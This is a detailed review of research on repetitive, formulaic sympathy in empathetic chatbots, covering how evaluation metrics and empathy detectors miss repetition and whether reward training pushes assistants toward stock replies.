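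Qi's own system, from July 2026, is a small research model built on CEM's code. It keeps the frequency-aware loss, now multiplied by 2.0. It reaches a distinct-2 of 4.93 and an emotion accuracy of 46.1 percent, with almost the same perplexity as CEM. Because it also reads the situation description and gives the loss a larger weight, the new components can't explain all of the added variety. Removing a filter for irrelevant inferences raised accuracy slightly to 46.9 percent but lowered distinct-2 to 3.66, while simplifying how the decoder looks up inferences lowered accuracy to 45.0 percent and raised distinct-2 to 5.59. Removing the component that combines the conversation with the description lowered both. These are single training runs, so small differences mean little, but the results give no sign that variety follows from accuracy.

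### Choosing what the reply should do

Listeners respond to the same sad story in different ways. One asks what happened, another offers comfort, and a third says they know the feeling. In *EmpHi*, Chen, Li and Yang (2022) trained a classifier to recognise eight of Welivita and Pu's intents, plus a ninth category for everything else, and applied it to MIME's replies. When speakers were sad, MIME mostly just sympathised, usually with "I am sorry to hear that", while human listeners replied with many different intents.

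EmpHi predicts the probability of each of the nine intents, samples one according to those probabilities, and generates a reply to match. The decoder receives the chosen intent as a vector and can also copy words from a list of 30 that are typical of that intent. The list for sympathising begins with "sorry" and "hear", and the list for agreeing begins with "know" and "understand".

EmpHi's mix of intents almost exactly matched that of the human listeners. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.025 between EmpHi and the humans. It was 1.5 for MoEL, 1.9 for MIME and 4.6 for a Transformer also trained to predict the emotion. Judges gave EmpHi 3.48 for empathy and 3.66 for relevance. MoEL scored 3.18 on both, and human replies scored 4.04 and 4.40.

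A human-like mix of intents doesn't guarantee that each message gets a suitable one, because a program that ignored the message and drew intents at random in the human proportions would also have a divergence near zero. EmpHi's replies had the same intent as the human listener's 26.8 percent of the time. Random draws in the proportions of Welivita and Pu's hand count would match about 16 percent of the time, and always asking a question would match about 24 percent, so the message seems to influence EmpHi's choice only moderately. Chen and colleagues point out that several intents may suit the same message, which makes a much higher figure unrealistic.

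Even with varied intents, EmpHi's wording was also far less diverse than that of human listeners. Its distinct-2 was 5.3 percent, compared with 4.5 for MoEL, 1.3 for MIME and 43.2 for the human listeners in the same test. But it could avoid some bad mistakes. When a speaker recalled a second date with their future wife that had lasted about twelve hours, the emotion-predicting Transformer replied, "That is so sad, I'm sorry to hear that." EmpHi replied, "That 's awesome! How long have you been together?"

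Other questions fitted less well. One speaker was proud that his wife had got a job at Microsoft without going to a four-year college. EmpHi gave questioning a probability of 29 percent, second only to acknowledging, and generated "How long have you been working?" Chen and colleagues conclude that the system can predict that a question would be suitable but doesn't understand the conversation well enough to find one worth asking.

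## Why empathy evaluations missed the repetition

Judges rated MIME and EmpHi above MoEL and preferred CEM to both MoEL and MIME, yet all four systems still used stock sentences. To explain how a system can earn good ratings while repeating itself, Lee and colleagues imagine a program that only ever answers "I'm happy to hear that" or "I'm sorry to hear that".

### Two replies and three questions

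Suppose researchers test this program in the usual way. They pick 100 messages and send each one, with the program's reply, to three crowdworkers. One worker sees "My cat is sick" and "I'm sorry to hear that", and rates the reply from 1 to 5 for empathy, relevance and fluency. The reply expresses concern, responds to the bad news and contains no mistakes, so the worker has little reason to mark it down. Another worker sees the same reply to a message that begins "I feel upset because" and reasons the same way. The program's average scores are high, but because workers rate each reply separately, the scores don't measure repetition across replies.

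A worker who rates several exchanges may notice the repetition, since a system with only two sentences has to repeat one by the third exchange. But the form has no place to report this, and the apology is still a relevant answer to the third message. Repetition is also harder to notice in real systems. If a chatbot gives the same apology in 10 percent of its replies, a worker who rates five replies has about an 8 percent chance of seeing it more than once.

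Asking workers which of two replies they prefer doesn't reveal repetition, because they still judge replies to one message at a time. Sabour and colleagues tested CEM this way, with 100 randomly chosen pairs for each comparison and three workers per pair. Workers could prefer a reply every time it appeared, even if CEM had already given it to dozens of other people.

Lee and colleagues' claim that judges would always consider the two-reply program empathetic, relevant and fluent is probably too strong, since some judges would surely find a bare apology inadequate. But Adiwardana and colleagues, who built the chatbot Meena at Google, tested a very similar program that answered questions with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok". Raters judged 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a version of the language model GPT-2 adapted for dialogue.

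Meena's developers therefore also asked whether each reply was specific to the conversation, and averaged the two percentages. The stock-answer bot scored 0 percent for specificity, so its average fell to 35 percent, against 51 percent for DialoGPT. The specificity question works because raters have to imagine other conversations in which the reply would fit, and so roughly estimate p(T), the reply's probability over all messages. But they can misjudge a reply such as "I'm sorry for your loss", which may look specific after news of a death even if the bot says it to every mourner. The question also doesn't cover repetition within a conversation, and about a third of the live chats with Meena contained repeats of earlier turns.

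### What 21 systems reported

Lee and colleagues surveyed 21 empathetic dialogue systems published at leading conferences over five years. According to their table, 15 teams had people rate replies on a scale and 17 had people choose between two systems. They write that every system came with a human study, but their table lists none for two of them. For automatic evaluation, 13 teams reported perplexity, 12 reported BLEU and 10 reported distinct-n.

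BLEU compares each reply with what the human listener wrote at the same point. Suppose the listener wrote "I'm sorry to hear that. What happened?" The stock reply "I'm sorry to hear that" matches five words in a row, while "Has the vet seen her?" matches none. Repeating the apology for the next message doesn't lower its score, and it may well match there too. Sabour and colleagues left BLEU out of their evaluation because earlier research had found it unsuitable for dialogue.

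Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a network assigns to human replies, so it doesn't reflect which replies the program picks during decoding. That is why sampling changed the replies from Li, Roller and colleagues' network but not the network's perplexity.

Distinct-n is calculated over all of a system's replies together, so it would expose the two-reply program. The two sentences contain six different two-word sequences. Over 5,255 replies of five words each, distinct-2 would be 6 divided by 26,275 words, or 0.02 percent. Over ten replies that include both sentences, it would be 6 divided by 50 words, or 12 percent, although the program is the same. The score therefore means little except when compared with the scores of systems that wrote the same number of replies of about the same length.

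Even then, the distinct metric is biased against long replies, as Liu, Sabour and colleagues showed in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*. They corrected this by dividing the number of different tokens by the number expected in a text of that length. The bias still affects recent comparisons. *Empathy-R1* (2025), which presents a model for long counselling texts, reports a distinct-1 of 0.785 for a rival, EmoLLM, and 0.375 for its own model, and attributes the rival's high score to its short replies.

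Distinct-n also measures variety in wording rather than meaning, so rewording an apology raises the score. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (Han, Kim and Chang, 2022) found the same weakness in most diversity measures.

A single empathy score can also be the same for systems with different faults. One system's replies may be warm but show no understanding of what happened, another's may show understanding but be cold, and both may average 3.5. Lee and colleagues point out that developers can't tell from such a score what to fix. It is also hard to tell which part of a system helped, so researchers may credit added emotion labels or commonsense knowledge with a gain that came from something else.

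Researchers still use much the same measures. *ES4R* (2026), on empathetic replies to speech, reports distinct-n, BLEU and ROUGE (another measure of word overlap), along with human comparisons and scores from the language model GPT-5. A model given one exchange at a time is no better placed than a crowdworker to detect replies repeated across exchanges.

### Detectors that ignore the message

Two of the 21 teams also used automatic empathy detectors, and the best-known detector may reward stock phrases. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, studied EPITOME, a detector trained on posts from Reddit and the peer-support network TalkLife. It looks for emotional reactions, interpretations of the person's experience, and questions that explore it. The researchers built a classifier that ignores the original post and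 only checks whether sentences in the reply resemble known empathetic ones. It did better than EPITOME on five measures, about as well on five and much worse on two. They then inserted stock sentences such as "I'm sorry" and "What happened?" into 1,000 unrelated replies from small talk and 1,000 from technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. EPITOME found an emotional reaction in 997 of the small-talk replies and 992 of the technical support replies. It found an interpretation in only 695 and 444, but in 990 and 989 when the inserted sentence was always "I feel the same way". The study covers only one benchmark, because few others label the empathy of individual replies in dialogue.

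Newer empathy detectors have related problems. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) criticises existing detectors for measuring little more than warmth and for letting a reply's length affect its score. It trains replacements on about 45,000 texts. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that changing a language model's internal activity could shift an automated empathy score, but does not show that people noticed a difference. Its human test had only six volunteers, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

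### Folding repeated phrases

Lee and colleagues designed a "response-trie" to look for repetition directly. A trie is a tree in which texts that begin the same way share a branch until they differ. Before building the trie, a program "folds" the replies by replacing recurring phrases with placeholders.

Their example has three short replies. The program scores every phrase of two or more words by multiplying its length by the number of times it occurs. "I am" has two words and occurs three times, so it scores 6. "I am so sorry" scores 4 × 3, or 12. "I am so sorry to hear" has six words and occurs twice, so it also scores 12, but the published example replaces the shorter phrase first, with a placeholder, A. In the second round, placeholders count as words. "A to hear" scores 3 × 2, or 6, the highest score left, so it becomes B.

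| Original reply | After the first fold | After the second fold |
|---|---|---|
| I am so sorry to hear that | A to hear that | B that |
| I am so sorry, stay strong | A, stay strong | A, stay strong |
| I am so sorry to hear the news | A to hear the news | B the news |

No phrase now occurs twice, so the folding stops. The tree for the original replies has 12 nodes, and the tree for the folded replies has eight, including two placeholders. These counts treat the comma as a word and leave out the root and the end markers. The tree shrinks more for systems that rely more on recurring phrases.

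Lee and colleagues call the folded replies templates, but these differ from the sympathy templates of today's assistants. Folding is reversible, so it can't change the number of different replies. Their template count is therefore the number of different replies, which a program could count without a tree. The tree also shows how much wording those replies share.

### 795 replies to 5,255 prompts

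Nine of the surveyed systems were trained on EmpatheticDialogues and had publicly available code. They were MoEL, MIME, CEM, EmpHi, EmoCause (2021), KEMP (2022), SEEK (2022), CARE (2022) and Rashkin and colleagues' original model. Lee and colleagues gave each system the same 5,255 prompts from the dataset's test conversations.

| Source of the replies | Different replies | Different first words | Placeholders, % of the folded tree |
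|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 5,201 | 407 | 13.1 |
| EmoCause | 4,795 | 759 | 22.7 |
| MIME | 4,719 | 17 | 26.7 |
| EmpHi | 3,386 | 25 | 35.3 |
| Original EmpatheticDialogues model | 2,614 | 37 | 39.4 |
| CARE | 1,921 | 21 | 46.9 |
| SEEK | 1,009 | 23 | 51.3 |
| MoEL | 984 | 20 | 53.7 |
| KEMP | 925 | 10 | 49.9 |
| CEM | 795 | 23 | 52.1 |

The human listeners almost never wrote the same reply twice, while CEM used each of its replies more than six times on average. Five of the eight later systems gave fewer distinct replies than the original model, although their developers had reported improvements. The count overstates variety, because "I am so sorry to hear that" and "I'm so sorry to hear that" count as two replies.

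A higher score on these measures is not always better. EmoCause began its replies with nearly twice as many different words as people did, which is odd for a system that learned from people. The count doesn't measure whether those openings made sense.

Two further measures concern what the replies contain. For specificity, Lee and colleagues took See and colleagues' measure of how rare a reply's words are. If R is the number of replies in a collection and c(w) the number that contain the word w, the rarity of w is

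log(R / c(w))

which they rescale so that the commonest word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1. In a collection of 1,000 replies whose commonest word appears in 500 and whose rarest appears in one, a word that appears in 20 would get 0.52. A reply's score is the average over its words. Most systems came within 0.005 of the original model, and four scored below it. All of them scored below the human listeners.

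The other measure was reflection, which in counselling means showing clients that you have understood what they said. PAIR, a model built to give feedback to trainee counsellors, rates it from 0 to 1. Six systems scored below the original model, and all but one scored below the human listeners. But the human listeners also scored low, so a system that copied them perfectly would still do badly by a counsellor's standard. Lee and colleagues caution that PAIR may be less accurate on everyday chat than on the kind of conversation it was trained on.

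The specificity result is weaker evidence than the count of replies. Specificity is measured by word rarity, regardless of the message, so nonsense made of rare words scores well. A low score does suggest common wording, and the low scores for systems such as CEM and MoEL are consistent with the count.

### CEM against MIME

Lee and colleagues' counts seem to conflict with Sabour and colleagues' comparison, in which CEM had the highest distinct-2 and MIME nearly the lowest. In Lee and colleagues' test, MIME gave almost six times as many different replies as CEM.

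| Measure | CEM | MIME |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-2, % (Sabour and colleagues) | 2.99 | 1.90 |
| Words per reply (Sabour and colleagues) | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different replies (Lee and colleagues) | 795 | 4,719 |
| Size of the folded tree, % of the unfolded one (Lee and colleagues) | 38.6 | 34.9 |

Reply length explains part of the difference. MIME's replies are a third longer than CEM's, and distinct-2 divides the number of different two-word sequences by the total number of words. If both systems answered 5,255 prompts at these average lengths, CEM produced about 1,510 different sequences and MIME about 1,280. CEM's lead is then 18 percent, compared with 57 percent on distinct-2.

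Counting different replies and counting different two-word sequences can rank two chatbots in opposite orders. A chatbot that makes every reply from one of 20 openings, one of 20 middles and one of 20 endings can produce 8,000 different replies from only 60 phrases. A second chatbot with 800 complete sentences that share little wording has fewer possible replies but can use more different two-word sequences.

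MIME seems closer to the first chatbot. Its replies about the old photographs and the puppy differed, but both opened with "That is so sweet". CEM seems closer to the second, since 795 replies of about ten words can easily contain 1,510 different two-word sequences. Folding shrinks MIME's tree slightly more than CEM's, which gives some support to this reading.

MIME also draws its mixtures of emotions at random. If it does so when it replies as well as during training, some of its 4,719 replies may differ by chance rather than because of what the speaker said, and those differences add no information about the message. The reply counts limit the information a reply can carry about the message to 12.2 bits for MIME and 9.6 bits for CEM, but how close either system comes to its limit is unknown.

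All of this assumes that the two teams tested systems that behaved alike, which they may not have. Sabour and colleagues retrained the earlier systems themselves, while Lee and colleagues generated replies in a separate test, and small differences in training or decoding can change the replies a lot. Sabour and colleagues measured MoEL's distinct-2 at 2.1 percent, while Chen and colleagues measured it at 4.5 percent. To settle the matter, someone would have to calculate both measures on the same replies.

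### Replayed conversations and live ones

Lee and colleagues did not check their new measures against people's judgments, and they say a human study would be needed before anyone used them as a benchmark. So the counts show that the systems repeated themselves, but not how much users would mind or whether they would prefer a system with 2,000 replies to one with 1,000.

Lee and colleagues also avoided live conversations, replaying ones from the dataset so that all nine systems would receive the same prompts. A speaker's second message depends on the listener's first reply, so live conversations would soon have diverged. At each turn, a system received everything the two people had written so far and produced the next reply. The researchers recorded that reply, then restored the human listener's original words before moving on to the next turn. This makes the comparison fair, but a system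 never has to continue from its own earlier reply, and no speaker can object when it repeats an apology.

*iEval* (Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu, 2022) tested four chatbots in live conversations. They were MIME, a small version of Roller and colleagues' chatbot, a system called MEED that predicts what kind of reply to give, and a plain network with the same training as MEED. Each of 240 crowdworkers talked to every chatbot both as a person in a happy situation and as a person in an unhappy one, then sorted the chatbots into bad, okay and good.

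MIME came last. Its first replies were usually passable, but its replies made less sense as the conversation went on. It told someone who was alone at night and hearing noises, "that is a good thing to be in the world", and then, "i am sure that you are a good feeling." Both would still raise a count of distinct replies. Roller and colleagues' chatbot came first. It was also by far the largest and had trained on about 1.5 billion Reddit comments.

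The workers also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The rating for making sense best predicted a chatbot's rank, with a coefficient of 1.01, followed by empathy at 0.35 and repetitiveness at −0.32. A one-point increase in repetitiveness was therefore associated with about the same drop in rank as a one-point decrease in empathy. These are correlations, and a worker who disliked a chatbot may have given it worse ratings on everything. Still, people who had a chance to notice repetition evidently ranked chatbots lower for it.

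Workers didn't always prefer the less repetitive system. They found the plain network more repetitive than MEED, and the plain network once began three replies in a row with "That sounds like a good idea". Workers ranked MEED higher in happy conversations but the plain network higher in unhappy ones. When a speaker said that people were firing guns in the neighbourhood, MEED asked "What kind of guns?" and then asked again what kind they were. Svikhnushina and colleagues suggest that someone in distress would rather have a generic but safe reply than a question that leads away from their feelings. They based this explanation on reading the chats and did not test it separately.

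### What a test has to sample

A user in a live conversation can notice a chatbot repeating itself, but can't see whether it gives other users the same replies. A test can detect this only by collecting replies to many messages and comparing them. Gueorguieva and colleagues worked at this scale when they looked for a shared order of moves in current models' replies.

The choice of messages matters as much as their number. If half are happy and half are sad, the two-reply program will seem to respond to what people say, but a hundred messages about different deaths would show that it doesn't. Messages from EmpatheticDialogues need to be chosen carefully, because Svikhnushina and colleagues found large clusters of conversations about similar situations in the dataset. These researchers picked their scenarios by hand to vary the topics.

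A test should also send each message several times. If the replies to one message differ as much as the replies to different messages, the variety comes from chance. Another check is to keep the words the same and change the situation. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process speech, pairs the same recorded utterance with different backgrounds that change its meaning. A system that gives the same reply each time has not accounted for the change in meaning.

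Some recent evaluations do look for stock replies. *MindEval* (2025) scores mental health conversations over several turns, and its rubric reserves the lowest marks for faults such as apologies repeated without reason and replies that feel "templated or formulaic". But it judges each conversation separately, so it could miss a formula that appears only once in each. *EmoStance* (2026) reports how often a system gives generic replies across the whole EmpatheticDialogues test set, separately from people's preferences. The paper states that its own system was neither the most varied nor the least generic of those compared. It counts a reply as generic if it matches a fixed list of rules or has at most four tokens, so it would include a specific question such as "Which vet?" but might miss a reworded apology.

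People could judge the connection between message and reply more directly by playing the guessing game. A judge would read one reply and two messages with the same emotion, such as one about a sick cat and one about a failed exam, and say which message the reply answered. With the two-reply program, the judge would be right only by chance, half the time. The same would be true of the chatbot with a random quotation for every message, because the judge has no copy of its table. "Has the vet seen her?" would be easy to match to the message about the cat. The programs' scores would be compared with scores for the human listeners' replies to the same messages, since people sometimes just say they are sorry too. Judges would still have to rate kindness separately, because a cruel remark about the cat would also be easy to match.

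## Does the same failure follow from training on rewards?

Early chatbots repeated their apologies because a program picked the most probable reply after likelihood training. Present assistants normally sample their replies, and developers also train them on rewards, so predicting the same habit takes a different argument. It can run like this:

1. People, or models standing in for them, score replies one at a time.
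2. Some reply, or some pattern of reply, scores acceptably after almost any message about feelings.
3. Training enlarges any small advantage that this reply has.
4. Developers' evaluations don't compare replies across conversations, so nobody notices the repetition and corrects it.

Therefore assistants will converge on formulaic sympathy.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a stock reply can score acceptably after every message even if a better reply would score higher each time. It would follow only if the stock reply were the best the model could do, or at least the best it could safely do.

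### What a separate score leaves out

Reward training mostly scores replies one at a time. Suppose a thousand people write in about a thousand different troubles. A model that sends them all the same sentence, scoring 0.8 each time, gets the same average reward as one that writes a thousand different replies scoring 0.8 each. Unlike the likelihood loss, a reward doesn't penalise overusing a reply unless developers add a term for it. GRPO, a common training method, compares replies with each other, but only replies to the same message.

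A rater who sees a single reply can still mark it down for being generic, as Google's raters did with Meena. But the rater can't tell from one reply that thousands of others make the same moves in the same order, with details changed to fit each conversation. Raters who score replies separately can therefore catch a bare "I'm sorry to hear that" more easily than a sympathy template.

### From 10 percent to 86 percent

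If training maximises the reward and nothing else, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring text, a result that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, set out what the best possible model then looks like. If β is the strength of the penalty, the probability of each reply is proportional to

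(starting probability) × exp(reward / β)

In an invented example, a model uses a stock pattern 10 percent of the time. The pattern scores 0.8, all other replies score 0.6, and β is 0.05. The difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the pattern by exp(0.2 / 0.05), or about 55, and its share rises to

(0.1 × 55) / (0.1 × 55 + 0.9)

which is about 86 percent. With β at 0.2 the share would be only 23 percent, and with β at 0.02 it would be more than 99.9 percent. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that strength, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one reply more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started out equally probable.

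If every reply scores the same, reward training leaves the pattern at 10 percent. Picking the most probable reply would return the pattern every time, as long as each alternative is rarer. Unlike picking the most probable reply, reward training can therefore make the pattern more common only when scores differ.

The amplification also raises any higher-scoring reply relative to the formulaic one. Suppose the invented example also includes a specific reply that starts at 1 percent and scores 0.9. With β at 0.05, the formulaic reply ends up with 53 percent and the specific reply with 39. With β at 0.02, the specific reply ends up with 94 percent. It overtakes the formulaic reply when β falls below about 0.043. Training hard on a reward is thus a good way to get rid of a formulaic reply, provided that a specific one scores higher.

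Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, dispute the reassuring result for equal scores. They analyse a simplified model in which each reply has its own adjustable score, and training without a penalty changes that score at a rate of

(probability of the reply) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the model initially produces the formula 10 percent of the time and a good specific reply 1 percent of the time. Both replies receive a reward of 0.8, and all others receive 0.6. Both are above average by the same amount, but the formula's score rises ten times as fast because the model produces it ten times as often, so its lead over the equally good reply keeps growing.

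This effect occurs only when some replies earn less than others. If every reply earned 0.8, none would be above average, and their probabilities would change only through random drift. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is unavoidable even at equal rewards is therefore too strong. They also analyze the path that training takes, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues give a formula for where it ends. With a penalty and enough training, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good replies should return to its starting value. Some developers omit the penalty and so have no assurance that this will happen.

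### The cost of misreading someone

A stock reply might be the best one available because specific replies are risky. Suppose someone writes, "Mum moved into a care home today." A chatbot could answer, "You must be relieved that she's safe", which is kind if the person is relieved but painful if they feel guilty. A stock reply such as "That must be a lot to take in" is suitable in both cases.

Let a specific reply score 0.9 if it reads the person correctly and 0.2 if it doesn't, while the formula always scores 0.8. These numbers are invented too. If q is the chance of a correct reading, the specific reply scores on average

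0.9 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7 × q

This exceeds 0.8 only when q is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. The match with the 86 percent in the earlier example is a coincidence. A model that reads people correctly 70 percent of the time earns 0.69 with specific replies, so it does better with the formula. If it initially used the formula in 10 percent of its replies and specific replies in the rest, training with β at 0.05 would raise the formula's share to 50 percent. For a model that reads people correctly 95 percent of the time, the same training would lower that share from 10 percent to 3 percent.

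So a more capable model should drop the empty sentence, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument predicts. There are two limits on this. Some messages don't contain enough information for any reader to tell how the writer feels. A model can also avoid both the empty sentence and a guess by asking how the person feels, or by restating what they said, which is specific and hard to get wrong. A reply that acknowledges the feeling, repeats the facts and then offers something useful avoids most of the risk of misreading, and the assistants in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study paraphrased the message in nearly all of their replies. That risk could therefore help explain why models follow this template, even after it no longer explains the empty sentence.

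The threshold depends heavily on how raters score the safe reply. If they gave it 0.5, the specific reply would score higher on average whenever q was above 43 percent. Such scores may be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people often have no real preference about minimal exchanges, such as greetings and acknowledgments, and rate them mainly because the task requires it. It recommends leaving such content out of preference data or, failing that, asking only whether a reply is acceptable. For sympathy, the second suggestion could backfire. If an acceptable reply scores 1 and an unacceptable one 0, the safe reply always scores 1 and the specific reply averages q, so the safe reply scores higher unless the model never misreads anyone.

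### A taste for familiar text

Raters may also simply like familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

where α measures how much raters favour text that the starting model finds probable. Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible model makes the probability of each reply proportional to

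(starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

An exponent above 1 makes common replies more common even when their true quality is the same. In the example of the thousand people, 100 say "I don't know" and 900 each say something different. If all the replies are equally good and α equals β, the exponent is 2. "I don't know" then has a weight of 0.1², or 0.01, and the 900 others have a combined weight of 900 × 0.001², or 0.0009, so the share of "I don't know" rises from 10 percent to 92 percent. As the exponent grows, the result approaches what a search for the most probable reply would give. In this case reward training can reproduce the old failure, but because of raters' taste rather than the search.

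To test whether α is positive, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more probable reply as more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. (A base model has only learned to predict text and hasn't yet been trained as an assistant.) According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more preference data doesn't remove effects of this kind.

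The evidence for a preference for familiar text is stronger than the evidence for a particular amount of sharpening. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so 0.57 can't be put directly into the exponent. This matters for sympathetic replies because a short stock sentence has a much higher total probability than a long, thoughtful reply, but not necessarily a higher average. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text may also be a preference for better text, since two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and that quality falls at both ends of the probability range.

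The same paper reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes how strongly the model favors predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This counts against a spiral in which each generation of model judges rewards more predictable text than the last. A judge could still have a steady preference for familiar text from the start.

### Two systems rewarded for empathy

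The closest experiments to the argument reward empathy itself. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, built PARTNER, which rewrites replies that volunteers post on the peer-support network TalkLife. It can insert a sentence, replace one, or stop. The researchers foresaw that a system could "solve" the task by turning every reply into something like "That must have been really hard for you", so they gave it a reward with four parts:

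- the increase in empathy, as scored by a detector
- fluency
- how well a new sentence fits the rest of the reply
- the mutual information between the reply and the message

The last part is the reverse form of Li and colleagues' 2015 score, with its two terms weighted equally.

PARTNER first learned from examples by likelihood training and then from the reward. Specificity here means the similarity between a language model's numerical representations of the message and the reply.

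| Version | Gain in empathy | distinct-2 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.424 | 0.9027 |
| With the full reward | 1.64 | 0.381 | 0.9052 |
| Without the mutual-information part | 1.61 | 0.386 | 0.9045 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain in empathy and lowered distinct-2 by 10 percent. We would expect this if the argument is right, though the drop in distinct-2 is small and longer replies could explain part of it. In addition, the empathy detector was EPITOME, and stock phrases easily score well on it.

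When Sharma and colleagues removed the part of the reward meant to prevent generic replies, variety rose very slightly and specificity fell very slightly. They had tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for each part of the reward, and chose 0.1 for this one and 1 for empathy. Half of this part also rewards replies that are probable given the message, as stock sentences usually are. Clinical psychology students still found the full version more empathic than the version without this part in about 55 percent of comparisons.

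By contrast, *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EmpRL, which rewards a reply for matching the level of empathy in the human listener's reply rather than for showing as much empathy as possible. Three detectors rate emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration as absent, weak or strong, and the reward is highest when the system's reply gets the same three ratings as the listener's. Adding an apology can therefore lower the reward if the listener only asked a question.

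The researchers trained T5, a pretrained language model with 220 million parameters, on EmpatheticDialogues, and then applied the reward with a penalty. Distinct-2 rose from 25.2 percent to 29.0. It stayed at 25.1 when they kept the reinforcement learning and the penalty but removed the empathy reward, so the empathy reward caused the increase. Some of the added variety may just be looser wording, because perplexity also rose, from 11.95 to 12.90. Removing the penalty raised both Distinct-2 and perplexity further.

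EmpRL may differ from PARTNER because no single sentence scores well everywhere under EmpRL's reward, since listeners did different things in different conversations. Even so, a reply needs little detail to score well. Three ratings with three levels each give 27 combinations, so a system that had one stock reply for each combination and always chose the right one could get nearly the maximum reward. Its replies would convey at most 4.8 bits about the message, slightly less than a system with one stock reply for each of the 32 emotion labels could convey.

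Ma and colleagues also show that variety of wording is a poor test of whether replies follow a template. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT that they tested had a distinct-2 of 24.0 percent, close to T5's, yet 47 percent of its sampled replies restated the emotion and then added some information.

### Variety before and after training

Companies don't publish experiments in which only the sympathy reward changes, but some open models come with a saved copy from each stage of training. The stages are usually supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on example replies, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. The most common form of preference optimisation, DPO, trains the model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, without a separate reward model.

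Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how much a model's continuations of the same poem differed in meaning. For Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after DPO. Each stage roughly halved the variety, but supervised fine-tuning, which trains on likelihood, lowered the score by 24.6 points, while DPO, which trains on preferences, lowered it by 10.

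Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested three versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 outputs for every prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. The table gives changes in this variety as percentages of the base model's.

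| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all of its variety, even though Olmo's developers used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. On this evidence, the runaway growth that Sinha and colleagues derive was weak in practice. But most of these rewards checked answers to mathematics problems, code or formatting instructions, and none measured sympathy. The strict reward for working code left 88 percent of the variety, while the reward for following instructions left 99 percent. RL-Zero also improved much less than the two fully trained versions. Its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while theirs won more than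 97 percent of comparisons.

The large loss of variety at supervised fine-tuning is partly evidence against blaming rewards. However, Think's example replies came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through their own training. A model that copies such replies can pick up a habit that rewards created in the models that wrote them. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's loss to its reliance on these two narrow sources. Instruct learned from more sources and regained some variety during supervised fine-tuning, then lost it under DPO.

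Other work gives different causes for the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing, which may be an improvement for factual questions. The review also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that supervised fine-tuning can make output either less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and the dataset.

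These studies are consistent with a shift from repeating sentences to repeating content. In stories written by Olmo's Think version, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different replies or different two-word sequences would have shown an improvement.

These studies don't show that replies became generic, though, because nearly all of them compare several replies to the same prompt, while the argument concerns variety across messages. They measure H(T|S), the second term in the formula for mutual information, which can be zero even when every message gets a different reply. Karouzos and colleagues cite one paper that measured both kinds of variety, in which Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety across inputs as well as within them. This result is more relevant,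 though it doesn't concern sympathy either.

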